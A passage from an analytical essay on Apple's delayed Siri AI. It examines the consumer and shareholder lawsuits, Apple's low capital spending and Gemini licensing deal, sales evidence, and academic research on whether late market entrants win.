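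Apple kept that promise. Siri AI arrived on 14 September 2026, about twenty-seven months after the first announcement and well over a year after the latest date in Apple's original schedule. At the launch event in June, Apple was again presenting its pace as a virtue. Federighi said that some rivals "appear to be racing forward" without clear regard for the people AI is meant to serve.

Some analysts did praise Apple for going slowly, according to an AFP article in The Express Tribune, *Apple tries again on AI, turns to Google for help* (2026), but they were praising it for staying out of its rivals' enormous spending on data centres. That may well have been a deliberate and sensible decision, but it has little bearing on Siri. Apple could have spent cautiously on data centres and still delivered the assistant on time, or at least kept quiet about it until it was ready. Francisco Jeronimo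 of the research firm IDC spoke more directly about the product. In June 2025 he described that year's conference as "careful calibration" and thought Apple still had a workable plan for AI that would take longer to carry out.

### The lawsuits

Buyers of the phones began suing Apple less than two weeks after the postponement. Peter Landsheft filed the first suit in federal court in San Jose on 19 March 2025, accusing Apple of false advertising and unfair competition, as Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported. Other buyers brought similar cases, and by July their lawyers had combined the suits into a single complaint with 69 plaintiffs and 54 claims under the consumer laws of nearly every state.

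The buyers' lawyers, Clarkson, Danitz, King and colleagues (2026), alleged in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* that Apple had shown the personal Siri features as fully working, including in a commercial in which the actor Bella Ramsey used them, when they did not yet exist. The buyers said they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them at all, if they had known. Their lawyers also cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature.

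The National Advertising Division, the Better Business Bureau's advertising watchdog, had already found that the phrase "available now" in Apple's campaign gave people the impression that the new Siri came with the phone. Apple later removed the phrase from its Apple Intelligence page, according to *Tim Cook, Apple, and AI* (2025).

According to CTV News, the plaintiffs accused Apple of promoting capabilities that "will not exist for two or more years". Siri AI came out six days less than two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale, slightly sooner than the plaintiffs had predicted.

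Apple replied that it had delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that they would arrive over time. This is a reasonable defence of the June 2024 press release, which did say that some features would come later, but a weaker one of the commercial, because someone who sees an actor use a feature in an advertisement for a phone about to go on sale will probably assume that the phone can do it. The other features also do little for a person who bought the phone for the missing one.

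The two sides reached an agreement in principle in December 2025 and signed it on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers every iPhone 16 model and the two iPhone 15 Pro models that people in the United States bought between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, about 37 million phones in all. Buyers must state that they expected a Siri feature and did not receive it. The payment starts at $25 per phone and can rise to $95 if few people claim, or fall if many do.

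If the lawyers receive the full $70 million they may ask for, about $174 million will be left after other costs, enough to pay $25 for each of roughly 7 million phones, or about one in five of those covered. Apple earned $23.4 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2025, so $250 million is about one day's profit.

Judge Noël Wise gave the deal provisional approval on 17 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) required notices to buyers to start going out by 31 August, which was also Cook's last day as chief executive. The claims period was then due to run until the end of November. The final hearing is on 29 September 2027, and nobody receives money until the court gives final approval.

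In its order, the court said it had made no decision about whether the accusations were true. Apple may have settled because it expected to lose, or because $250 million was cheaper than years of litigation. The buyers' lawyers reviewed tens of thousands of pages of technical, marketing and internal documents, which could have helped show what Apple knew and when. A trial would have made much of that material public, but the settlement makes a trial unlikely.

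A separate case could still answer that question. Shareholders first sued in June 2025, accusing Apple of understating how long the Siri work would take, according to GigaLaw's *Shareholders Sue Apple for Overstating Progress on AI Features*. South Korea's National Pension Service now leads the suit. Its complaint of 28 January 2026 names Cook and Federighi among the defendants and covers people who bought Apple shares between 3 May 2024 and 1 May 2025. (It also accuses Apple of misleading investors about a court order on App Store payments, an unrelated matter.)

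The fund makes a more serious accusation than the phone buyers did, because it alleges that Apple's executives knew. National Pension Service's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) contends that Apple "barely had a functional prototype" and that its AI division acknowledged internally that it could not deliver the features as advertised. Elsewhere it claims that no functional model existed at all. Federighi's account is compatible with a barely functional prototype but not with the absence of one. The fund would have to prove all of these allegations.

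On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report in Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) identifies the features as personal context and onscreen awareness. In August 2026, the case page of the fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Apple, Inc*, listed the written arguments on Apple's request as complete but gave no ruling. In a third case, shareholders are suing over the delay on Apple's behalf.

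Apple's argument in court fits poorly with "best, not first". Apple says it sincerely expected to deliver Siri sooner and was wrong. That is probably true, and it is a good defence against the accusation of fraud, but it also means that Apple did not plan the delay.

### Choice or failure?

Apple could have released the first version in spring 2025 and chose not to. The software worked most of the time, and Apple had already promised it to millions of phone buyers. Releasing the features with a "beta" label would have spared the company an embarrassing announcement and perhaps some of the lawsuits. Apple accepted the embarrassment and the legal risk, and Cook's rule is a good explanation of why. His critics should give him credit for this, especially those who complained about the faulty news alerts Apple released.

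But Apple made that choice only after the project had gone wrong. It had set itself a deadline of December or spring and missed both. Its executives treated this as a crisis, and Cook took Siri away from the person in charge. None of this fits a company that had decided to take its time, and the months Apple spent advertising an unfinished product fit even less well.

The change of design is harder to classify, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it came from high standards or a poor choice of approach. Walker's figures suggest that both played a part, since many companies would have refused to release an assistant that failed up to a third of the time, but some might have released it.

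Ulanoff suspected that Apple's privacy principles had slowed the work, though he called this guesswork, and the pension fund makes a similar allegation in its complaint. If they are right, part of the delay resulted from Apple's deliberate choice to protect privacy, which many of its customers value. Apple's executives did not offer this explanation in June 2025, even though it would have been more flattering than the one they gave.

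The critics are mostly right about the personal Siri. Apple chose not to release a bad version, but only because it had failed to build a good one. The evidence about the earlier delay, which Cook was discussing in October 2024, is much weaker. It consists mainly of what some unnamed employees believed about Apple's technology. Apple's internal plans from 2022 and 2023 would be needed to show whether the company had decided to hold back or had not anticipated ChatGPT.

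## The case that waiting saved money and cost few customers

Some analysts and columnists think it hardly matters whether Apple chose to wait or failed to build Siri on time. Either way, they argue, the company kept its customers, stayed out of an extremely expensive race and could then buy the technology it lacked. A reader commenting on MacDailyNews' *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) wrote that, "whether volitional, or not," Apple was in an incredible position because it had not gone all in on AI.

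The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) defended Cook's approach in *Apple Grandmaster Tim Cook Is Playing 3D Chess With AI*, published in April 2026, when Apple announced that Cook would step down. Mukunda called the smartphone a "choke point" in consumer technology because other companies have to go through it to reach their customers. As long as Apple held that position, he argued, weak AI did little damage to its profits. He contrasted Apple's restraint with Microsoft's costly attempt to compete in search with Bing, and said Apple's cash left it free to decide later what to do about AI.

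That freedom is valuable when nobody knows which models will succeed or how much they will be worth. A company that has built data centres for one plan is stuck with them, while a company with cash can wait and buy whatever turns out to work, as long as the price stays reasonable.

Cook's defence depends on Siri being the best for the customer. Mukunda's argument could hold even if that defence fails, because it requires only that Siri be good enough to keep people from leaving.

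### Apple's spending in fiscal 2026

Apple's capital spending was $9,041 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 September 2026, according to *Apple, Adding It Up*, a newsletter's reading of the company's annual report (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That was less than 2% of its revenue and 29% less than it spent the year before.

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet had forecast a combined capital spend of more than $700 billion for 2026, about 77 times Apple's. Prior (2026) reported in *Apple's $9 Billion Capex Bet* that the four had already spent more than $600 billion over the four quarters before November. Alphabet alone spent more in one quarter than Apple would spend in five years at its current rate.

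The table compares Apple's last two fiscal years, in billions of dollars. The numbers come from Apple's filings, as reported in *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026), *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) and *Apple Inc. AAPL Cash Flow Statement* (opencapital.sh). Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays to run its business and buy long-term assets. Net cash is cash and investments minus debt.

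| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Research and development | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Share buybacks | about 91 | 86.4 |
| Free cash flow | about 99 | 136.1 |
| Net cash at year end | 33.8 | 56.8 |

Research is the exception to Apple's thrift. Its research budget rose by $11.2 billion, more than Apple's entire capital spending. Apple spent $11.7 billion on research in the June quarter alone, according to its *Condensed Consolidated Statements of Operations* (2026). Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, had said in April that AI investment would come on top of what Apple already planned to spend on its products. The research total also covers chips and new devices, so outsiders can't tell how much of it went on AI. Apple plainly did invest in AI, but it declined to build data centres on its rivals' scale.

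Investors found waiting attractive because of Apple's cash flow. Apple's free cash flow was roughly twice that of the four rivals combined, according to Prior. Amazon had a record outflow of about $42 billion, Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, and Meta's did so for the first time since 2012.

Apple spent much of its cash on buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares so that each remaining share is a claim on more of the profit. Apple had already spent $85.5 billion on buybacks in fiscal 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they don't show that shareholders received the money it saved on AI. The clearer change is in net cash, which grew by $23 billion in a year. Mukunda's argument depends on this reserve, and Cape Fear Advisors add that Apple has used little of its capacity to borrow.

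The four rivals' spending forecasts average $175 billion each. Apple's operations brought in $145 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, so matching that average would have taken all of it and another $30 billion, leaving nothing for buybacks or dividends. Oracle, which rents out computing power, shows the risk of such spending for a company with less money. It spent $28.5 billion on data centres and equipment in three months, then had to offer yields of 7% to 8.7% to borrow $10 billion more. Apple could borrow far more cheaply, but it would have been taking the same kind of risk.

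### The agreement with Google

In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's Foundation Models, the language models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies said these models would help run the more personal Siri due that year, and that Apple Intelligence would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

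The companies did not publish a price. The usual figure of about $1 billion a year comes from one reporter, Mark Gurman, who reported it for Bloomberg in November 2025, while the companies were still settling the terms. Apple may be paying more or less.

If the figure of $1 billion a year is right, the fee is trivial for Apple, which produces that much free cash flow in under three days. The $175 billion that the average rival planned to spend in 2026 would cover Apple's fee for 175 years.

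The arithmetic is correct, but it makes Apple's bargain look much better than it is. The four rivals are building mostly for purposes other than an assistant like Siri. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, whose payments help fund the data centres. Customers of Oracle, which also rents out computing power, prepaid $11.4 billion in the same quarter that it spent $28.5 billion. Meta uses its data centres largely for its own services, including advertising. Apple has no comparable rental business, so it would not have needed to spend $175 billion a year just to improve Siri.

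Apple's rivals also own what they buy. A data centre can earn money for many years and its chips for several, while Apple's fee buys one year's access to a model. If Apple stops paying, it may keep little beyond what its engineers have learned.

Training a model is a one-time cost, but running it costs money each time a server handles a request that a phone cannot. The reported fee may not include these running costs. Apple is paying for at least some of them separately, since it said Siri would use Private Cloud Compute. Hours before Apple filed its annual report, a column in *The Wall Street Journal* called the company a safe haven with "no big AI bills coming due". Cape Fear Advisors found commitments in the report for rent and licences that run to 2030.

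A made-up example shows how much these points matter. Suppose the average rival spent a tenth of its total, $17.5 billion, on equipment for its own assistant, and the equipment lasted five years. That would be $3.5 billion for each year of use. If Apple paid $2 billion a year to run Siri AI on top of the $1 billion fee, its yearly cost would be $3 billion, almost as much as the rival's. The rival would pay more if it bought as much equipment every year, as these companies have been doing. The real figures are not public, and the comparison could be more favourable to Apple. Apple probably did save a great deal of money, but the ratio of 175 to 1 doesn't show how much.

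Apple's saving also depends on Google's willingness to sell it a model. Google can sell Apple a good one cheaply because it has already paid to develop one for itself.

### A bill that has barely arrived

Siri AI came out twelve days before the end of Apple's fiscal year, so the record free cash flow includes almost none of the cost of running it for the public, apart from the summer's test versions.

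In July, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Cook how Apple would cover that cost. "I don't want to say that we have a complete plan for that," Cook replied, according to Snell's transcript. Snell explained in *He admit it!* (2026) that one part was in place by November, when Apple was giving iCloud+ subscribers more daily use of the AI features that run on its servers.

Apple will also spread the cost and the income over several years. When someone buys an iPhone, Apple treats a small part of the price as payment for included services, such as Maps and iCloud, and records that part as revenue gradually over the life of the phone. It is now adding Siri AI to those services. In a hypothetical case, if Apple assigned $30 of a $900 phone to these services and expected the phone to last three years, it would record $870 at the sale and $10 in each year of use. Parekh said that this change and the cloud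 costs would both affect Apple's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells.

He did not say by how much. Apple forecast a margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter, down from 47.9%. Evans lists the cost of introducing Siri AI as one cause of the drop, while Snell blames the whole drop on the price of memory chips. Prior reported that when another analyst asked in November whether Apple might need to spend more after such a lean year, Ternus said he was confident that its current spending was enough to carry out its plans.

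### Did customers leave?

Apple's sales figures show no sign that customers left. In the June 2026 quarter, the last full one under Cook, iPhone revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to $54.3 billion. Apple (2026) reported total revenue of $109.4 billion, up 16%. Cook said more people had upgraded to a new iPhone than in any previous June quarter, and that Apple had gained market share according to the research firm IDC.

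Fiscal 2026 was the best year in Apple's history. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion, and Evans put iPhone revenue at $254.1 billion, up 21%. All but the last twelve days of those sales came before Siri AI's public release. Apple had been promising a better Siri in 2026, so some buyers may have been counting on it, but they still bought before they could use it.

One-off tariff refunds account for little of Apple's annual profit of $132 billion. Apple received the refunds in the last two quarters, and they added 16 cents per share, or about $2.3 billion. Fox Business named them alongside iPhone sales as a reason for the record June results.

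Price rises are harder to dismiss. Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads in June, and the iPhone 18 costs about $100 more than earlier models, according to *Apple posts strong Q4 revenue in first earnings report for new CEO* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Snell pointed out that Apple no longer reveals how many devices it sells, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of higher prices from that of selling more devices. The warning is fair for the September quarter but matters less for the 22% rise in June, because that month's price increases did not cover the iPhone.

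China offers better evidence than the worldwide totals. Apple did not have approval to offer even the original Apple Intelligence features in mainland China until July 2026. If customers had been choosing phones mainly for AI, Apple should have struggled there. Instead, its revenue in Greater China, which also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, grew by 28% in fiscal 2026, almost twice as fast as the company's total. One region in one year can't prove much, since a weak previous year or a popular design could produce the same result. In the September quarter, sales in China were more than $1 billion below analysts' estimates, according to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI* (a newsletter writer, not Apple's finance chief), but they still grew 21%.

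Some customers even bought Apple's hardware because of AI. Cook said people were using the Mac mini to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and linking Mac Studio computers to run very capable models. Mac revenue grew 29% in the June quarter. Those buyers used models made by others, so Apple could profit from them without a good model of its own.

### What phone buyers say they want

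Surveys mostly support the idea that AI sells few phones. The technology site CNET asked American smartphone owners what would persuade them to upgrade. In 2024, 18% named AI features. In 2025 only 11% did, while far more named longer battery life.

In a late 2024 survey by the phone-resale site SellCell, 73% of iPhone owners who had tried Apple Intelligence said it added little or no value. Yet nearly half of the iPhone owners surveyed said AI features were an important factor in choosing a phone. They may want good AI but think Apple hasn't provided it.

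The Morgan Stanley survey that the iPhone buyers' lawyers cited doesn't show that Apple lost many customers by waiting. The upgraded Siri was the most popular Apple Intelligence feature in the survey, but the survey ranked Apple's AI features against each other. A person could want Siri more than new emoji and still buy the phone for its camera.

Parekh told analysts that 99% of American customers were satisfied with the iPhone 17 family, a figure from 451 Research. Surveys of this kind, however, leave out anyone who switched from the iPhone to something else.

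The questions in all these surveys are also about AI as a feature of the phone, which is a weakness because most people who want AI on an iPhone can install ChatGPT. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might truthfully say that AI played no part in choosing the phone, because every phone in the shop could run it. So the low numbers may show that buyers don't care whose AI they use, even if they do care about having AI. Apple is safe as long as the best assistants work about as well on an iPhone as on any other phone. If a rival's phone came with an assistant that could do much more than an app can, these survey answers would be of little use.

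### Why investors approved

Apple's market value was above $5 trillion in late July 2026 and about $5.04 trillion in early December, according to MacDailyNews. Prior reported that Apple's shares were up about 25% for the year as of 2 November, while those of the four big spenders ranged from down 11% to up 6%.

The year's gains in Apple's share price do not show that investors liked Siri. The price fell after the company announced Siri AI in June 2026, when investors could first see what the long wait had produced. The fall is weak evidence about the product, because traders may have expected the announcement or wanted something more. But it fits analysts' explanation for the gains during the rest of the year. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer said that Apple's "tepid approach" to spending on AI data centres preserved its cash, and that partnerships could improve its AI without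 the same financial risk. He was speaking after a sell-off in technology shares, when investors had begun to doubt that technology companies' AI spending would pay off.

Investors were therefore buying Apple partly as protection against an AI bust. Apple could look wise in November 2026 but foolish later if the data centres turn out to be very profitable. The companies that own them would then collect most of the profit, and shareholders might wonder why Apple kept so much cash.

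### What an earlier Siri might have earned

The iPhone 17 was very popular, but record sales can't show whether Apple would have sold more with a better Siri in 2024 or 2025. Customers also stay out of habit. Someone with years of photos in iCloud, an Apple Watch and a family group in Messages will put up with a poor assistant for a long time before taking the trouble to switch to Android. Apple's sales could therefore stay strong for years while that loyalty weakens.

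Losing 1% of iPhone sales could matter, but the loss would be nearly impossible to see in the accounts in a year when sales grew by 21%. One per cent of iPhone revenue in fiscal 2026 was about $2.5 billion. If the iPhone earns roughly the same gross margin as Apple's products overall, close to 40%, losing that revenue would reduce gross profit by about $1 billion, which is the reported annual price of Google's model.

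By the same calculation, joining the race would have been hard to justify. To earn back $175 billion in one year, Apple would have had to nearly triple iPhone sales. Even earning back the $3.5 billion a year in the earlier example would have required sales to rise by 3% or 4%. It is far from obvious that a better Siri would have achieved that, since few people say they upgrade for AI.

In 2026, Apple also could not make enough devices to meet demand, mainly because it could not get enough advanced processors. Cook called this "a demand forecast issue, to be candid", since the iPhone and the Mac had both sold much better than Apple expected. A better Siri could have lengthened the waiting lists that year without adding many sales. But this argument applies to only part of the delay, and Apple might have ordered more processors if it had known that a popular Siri was coming.

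Customers can also keep their iPhones but spend less with Apple. Services revenue, which includes the App Store and subscriptions, grew by almost 10% in the September quarter, its slowest rate in three years. In July a Morgan Stanley analyst had asked whether people were spending time with AI that they used to spend in parts of the App Store. In his answer, Parekh cited exchange rates, a weak market for mobile games, new App Store rules and the lack of a hit film like the previous year's *F1*, but did not mention AI. His reasons are plausible and may fully explain the slowdown, but a loss to chatbots would probably appear in services revenue first, well before people gave up their iPhones.

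The larger difficulty is that nearly all the savings came from not building enormous data centres, while any lost sales came from the late Siri. Apple could in principle have licensed a model in 2024 and released the new Siri sooner, for perhaps an extra $1 billion a year. That might not have worked, because Google's models were less capable then, Google might have refused or charged more, and a better model would not by itself have solved Apple's trouble combining the old Siri with the new one. Still, while the accounts show that Apple could afford to be late, they give no reason to think that it saved much by being late.

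Apple's results for the December quarter, due in early 2027, could provide a better test. At the end of July Apple still had no arrangement to offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, while American customers received it in September. If EU customers still lacked it over the holidays but bought the new iPhones as eagerly as Americans did, Siri AI probably sells few phones. The comparison will be imprecise because the Europe region in Apple's published figures also includes India, the Middle East and Africa.

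### The cost that Apple could not avoid

Apple stayed out of the race to build data centres, but it has to buy memory chips in the same market as the companies that joined. AI servers need huge amounts of memory. Three companies supply most of the type Apple uses, and the AI boom has caused a worldwide shortage of it.

Cook called the result a "hundred-year flood" in July, and said that Apple had raised prices reluctantly. The rises didn't cover the whole increase in its costs, so Apple was also "eating margin", as Snell put it. Excluding the tariff refunds, its gross margin fell from 49.3% in the March quarter to 46.9% in the September quarter. On the September quarter's sales, that difference is worth about $2.7 billion, or more than two and a half years of the reported Google fee. Apple attributed more than all of the decline it had forecast to memory, because cheaper components elsewhere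 had offset part of memory's effect.

This contradicts the claim that Apple escaped the cost of the AI boom, but it doesn't show that joining would have been better. Apple would have needed memory for its phones either way, and a large data-centre programme would have required more. The shortage does weaken the argument for keeping cash and deciding later, because that approach works best when the things a company may need are getting cheaper. Ternus said in November that he expected memory prices to keep rising after the holidays. In the September quarter alone, Apple increased its commitments to buy components and manufacturing by $33 billion.

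## Do late entrants usually win?

In his August 2025 speech to staff, Cook cited the Mac, iPod, iPhone and iPad as evidence that Apple can enter a market late and still win. Apple was not first with any of them, as he said, but he chose only successes, and they have less in common than he suggested.

### Cook's four examples

The Mac is the least convincing of Cook's examples. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), a study of who came first in fifty kinds of product, lists MITS, a small firm in New Mexico, as the first to sell a personal computer, in 1975, nine years before the Mac. The owner of MITS sold the company in 1977, and its computers soon disappeared. The Mac's great improvement was to let people use windows, icons and a mouse when most computers still needed typed commands. Yet the Mac never took over the market. The study lists IBM, which entered in 1981, as the leader,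 and PCs built to IBM's design went on to outsell the Mac many times over.

Apple had been selling computers since 1976, so it wasn't a newcomer when it launched the Mac in 1984. Golder and Tellis noted that many people wrongly thought Apple had pioneered personal computers and that its advertising encouraged the belief, whereas three decades later Cook was taking credit for Apple not having been first.

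The iPod fits Cook's story best. The South Korean company Saehan began selling its MPMan player in 1998, three years before Apple released the iPod. The first players held about an hour of music. By 2001 some rivals used hard disks that held far more, but their players were bulky and took hours to fill. Apple used a much faster cable and a disk small enough to fit in a pocket-sized player, and in 2003 it opened an online shop for single songs. The iPod came to dominate the market. The maker of the Rio, the best-known early player, was SonicBlue, which went bankrupt in 2003.

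IBM began selling the Simon, a touchscreen phone, in 1994, thirteen years before the iPhone, and dropped it within about a year. Apple's main rivals in 2007 were Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm, most of whose phones had small screens and physical keys. The iPhone had a large screen that responded to several fingers at once and a browser that showed ordinary web pages. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014, and BlackBerry stopped making its own phones in 2016. But Google's Android reached customers more than a year after the iPhone and now runs most of the world's smartphones. So Apple also lost to a later entrant in number of phones, although it has earned far more from phones than any Android maker.

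GRiD Systems sold a tablet in 1989, about twenty years before the iPad. Its owner, Tandy, left computer manufacturing in 1993. Several computer makers tried again with Windows tablets in 2002, but most of those needed a pen and ran software designed for a mouse. Apple designed the iPad for fingers, gave it the iPhone's apps and started the price at $499. Apple has led the tablet market for most of the time since.

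The pioneer had gone or no longer mattered in three of these markets by the time Apple's product arrived, and Saehan was never a strong competitor in the fourth. OpenAI, by contrast, was still growing quickly when Apple announced Siri AI. The iPhone is the best precedent for beating strong rivals, because Nokia and BlackBerry were thriving in 2007.

Apple also launched these products with much less trouble than it had with the new Siri. It showed the iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it in June. One reader of the MacRumors report on Cook's speech remarked that Apple wasn't first with the MP3 player either, but at least it hadn't kept making mistakes during the launch.

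### The cases Cook left out

Apple was early to voice assistants but lost its lead. It bought the start-up behind Siri in 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011, three years before Amazon released Alexa and more than four years before Google released Assistant. Amazon let outside companies add abilities to Alexa in 2015, while Apple opened Siri to them a year later and only for a few kinds of task, such as sending a message or booking a ride.

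Apple is an unusual latecomer to AI because it already had an assistant on hundreds of millions of phones when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Its position then was closer to Nokia's when the iPhone launched in 2007 than to Apple's at that time.

The HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, is the closest precedent for Siri AI because it was a late product built around an assistant. Apple released it in February 2018, more than three years after Amazon's first Echo and after missing its planned December 2017 release. Reviewers praised the sound but complained about Siri. The HomePod cost $349, when an ordinary Echo cost about $100. Apple stopped making the first model in 2021, and later models did not make it the market leader.

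Apple Maps was late and bad. Apple replaced Google's maps on the iPhone with its own in September 2012, seven years after Google Maps appeared, and users found towns missing or in the wrong place. Nine days later, Cook apologised and suggested that people use competitors' maps while Apple improved its own. Apple did improve them, but that took years of work after release.

The Vision Pro headset is an awkward case for a company that values being best. Apple began selling it in 2024, about eight years after Oculus released its first consumer headset. Reviewers admired its screens and its eye and hand tracking, and it may well have been the best headset on sale, but few people bought it. Apple also worked on a car for about ten years and gave up in February 2024 without showing it to the public.

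Cook left out successes too. Pebble and Samsung were selling smartwatches by 2013, two years before the Apple Watch, which went on to lead the market. AirPods became the best-known wireless earbuds, though they were not the first. The failure of Apple's Newton also supports his rule. Released in 1993, it was one of the first handheld computers and was widely mocked for its poor handwriting recognition. Palm succeeded three years later with a simpler and cheaper device.

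### Arguing from successes

Cook's list suffers from selection bias because he picked his examples by how they turned out. A company that enters ten markets late and succeeds in four will seem to succeed every time if its chief executive mentions only those four.

Apple's record still looks good on a fuller list, which adds the Watch, AirPods, Maps, the HomePod, the Vision Pro and the car to the four products Cook named. In about five of those ten cases, Apple came to lead the market or earn most of the profit in it. The list is incomplete and the scoring is rough, but few companies could match that record.

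Apple's successes were mostly devices whose main problem was that they were awkward to use, which Apple is very good at fixing. Among the failures, Siri and Maps needed enormous amounts of knowledge about the world, and many of their mistakes became visible only when millions of people used them. The HomePod had excellent hardware but was held back by Siri. An AI assistant has more in common with these products than with the iPod. Patterns are easy to find in ten cases after the event, so this is only a reason for caution, but it does weaken Cook's comparison.

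Cook also leaves out other companies' failed late entries. Microsoft released its Zune music player five years after the iPod, Amazon released its Fire Phone seven years after the iPhone, and HP withdrew its TouchPad tablet in 2011 after about seven weeks. All three companies were rich and capable, but people who praise the advantages of coming second rarely mention these products.

### What researchers have found

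Business schools once taught that being first was the way to win. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the evidence and identified three sources of advantage. A pioneer can build a lead in technology, take scarce assets before anyone else, and win customers who would later find it hard to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

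Late entrants sometimes do better because they can copy the pioneer's work cheaply and see which products customers want. They may also have newer technology, or face a pioneer too attached to its old product to respond, as Apple arguably was with Siri.

The figures available then mostly favoured pioneers. Studies of a large business database called PIMS put pioneers' average market share at about 29%. Golder and Tellis distrusted that number because the database covered only surviving businesses and those businesses classified themselves, with just over half claiming to be pioneers.

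Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books, many written when the products were new, to find out who had sold each product first. The answers were often surprising. For example, Chux sold disposable nappies eleven years before Pampers. In the 36 product categories with enough information, 47% of pioneers had failed. Pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and only 11% were still market leaders. Golder and Tellis had chosen some of the categories because they contained famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders, so a random sample might have made pioneers look even worse.

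The study also covered "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market first grew quickly. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Only 8% had failed, and 53% still led.

Golder and Tellis's findings do not show that a late entrant is likely to win, though they seem to support Cook. A company counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded, so the comparison with pioneers is uneven. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. If the pioneer leads 11% of the time, the other nine brands share the remaining 89%, or about 10% each. There were probably more late entrants than the study counted, because many small brands leave no record, and their average chance would then be lower.

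Cook's four examples illustrate that the winner is usually a late entrant. Most late entrants still don't win, however, and Apple needed to be an exception.

The findings on early leaders may even count against Apple. OpenAI did not make the first chatbot, but ChatGPT had the most users when the AI chatbot market began to grow quickly. That makes OpenAI the early leader, the kind of company that usually lasted in Golder and Tellis's study.

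The answer depends heavily on how broadly one defines a market. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, objected that Golder and Tellis had treated Xerox as a late entrant in copiers when it was the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. The same objection applies to the iPhone, which was a late smartphone but arguably the first of the modern kind, which would make it an example of the benefits of being first. Golder and Tellis, however, argued that if researchers may define markets as narrowly as they like, they can call every successful company a pioneer, and no evidence could disprove the advantage of being first.

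The results also depend on what researchers measure. Lieberman and Montgomery cited work by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Studies of survival conflict on whether being first helps, hurts or makes no difference.

### Late entrants with something better

*Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives a clearer idea of which late entrants succeed. It followed 13 prescription drug brands in two American markets during the 1970s and 1980s. Thirty-two doctors rated each brand's dosage, effectiveness, side effects and range of uses. In both markets, they rated the second brand to arrive as better overall than the pioneer. The second brands came out about six and three years after the pioneers, and by the last month of data they were outselling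 them by 74% and 85% respectively.

The other nine late entrants offered nothing better than the pioneer and sold far less. More than half of them had been on sale for less than two years, which explains some of the gap. Shankar and colleagues also found that the better newcomers, unlike the weaker ones, slowed the pioneers' growth and made the pioneers' marketing less effective.

These results show how a better product can overtake a pioneer, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose two markets where it already had.

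Their model is useful for thinking about Siri. It divides a brand's monthly sales into two parts:

sales = new trials + (repeat rate × everyone who has already tried it)

Apple can cheaply get people to try Siri AI because it comes with the phone, but getting them to return is harder. In a hypothetical case, if 100 million people tried Siri AI and 10% kept using it, Apple would have 10 million regular users. A rival that persuaded only 40 million people to try its app but kept half of them would have 20 million.

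Each successful drug was also better than every other brand in at least one respect and no worse in any other. To match them, Siri AI would have to beat other assistants at something people value, such as using personal context, without being worse at answering ordinary questions.

### When markets move quickly

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that a pioneer's chances depend on two speeds, how fast the technology improves and how fast customers adopt it. An unsigned article from June 2005 on Zawya, a business news site, sets out much the same argument in four cases:

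- If both are slow, as with vacuum cleaners, the pioneer has time to improve its product and find customers, and can dominate for decades.
- If the market grows quickly but the technology changes slowly, a pioneer with a strong brand and plenty of money can stay ahead. Sony still had about 48% of the personal stereo market ten years after it launched the Walkman.
- If the technology changes quickly but customers are slow to buy, the pioneer loses money for years while rivals bring out better versions.
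- If both are fast, the pioneer is very exposed. Netscape sold the first commercially successful web browser and then lost the market to Microsoft.

(Golder and Tellis would dispute the Walkman example, since they found that Panasonic had sold a personal stereo nine years before Sony.)

Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) developed the idea into a full theory in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, and later evidence has mostly supported it. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013) reviewed the field in *Entry-timing strategies* and reported that several studies had found early entrants struggling to keep any advantage when technology changed rapidly. Newer companies could start with the latest technology, while early ones were tied to what they had already built. The review also cited research on hard disk makers, which found that entering early helped only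 companies with strong technology. Two of the three reviewers had proposed the theory, so they were not neutral.

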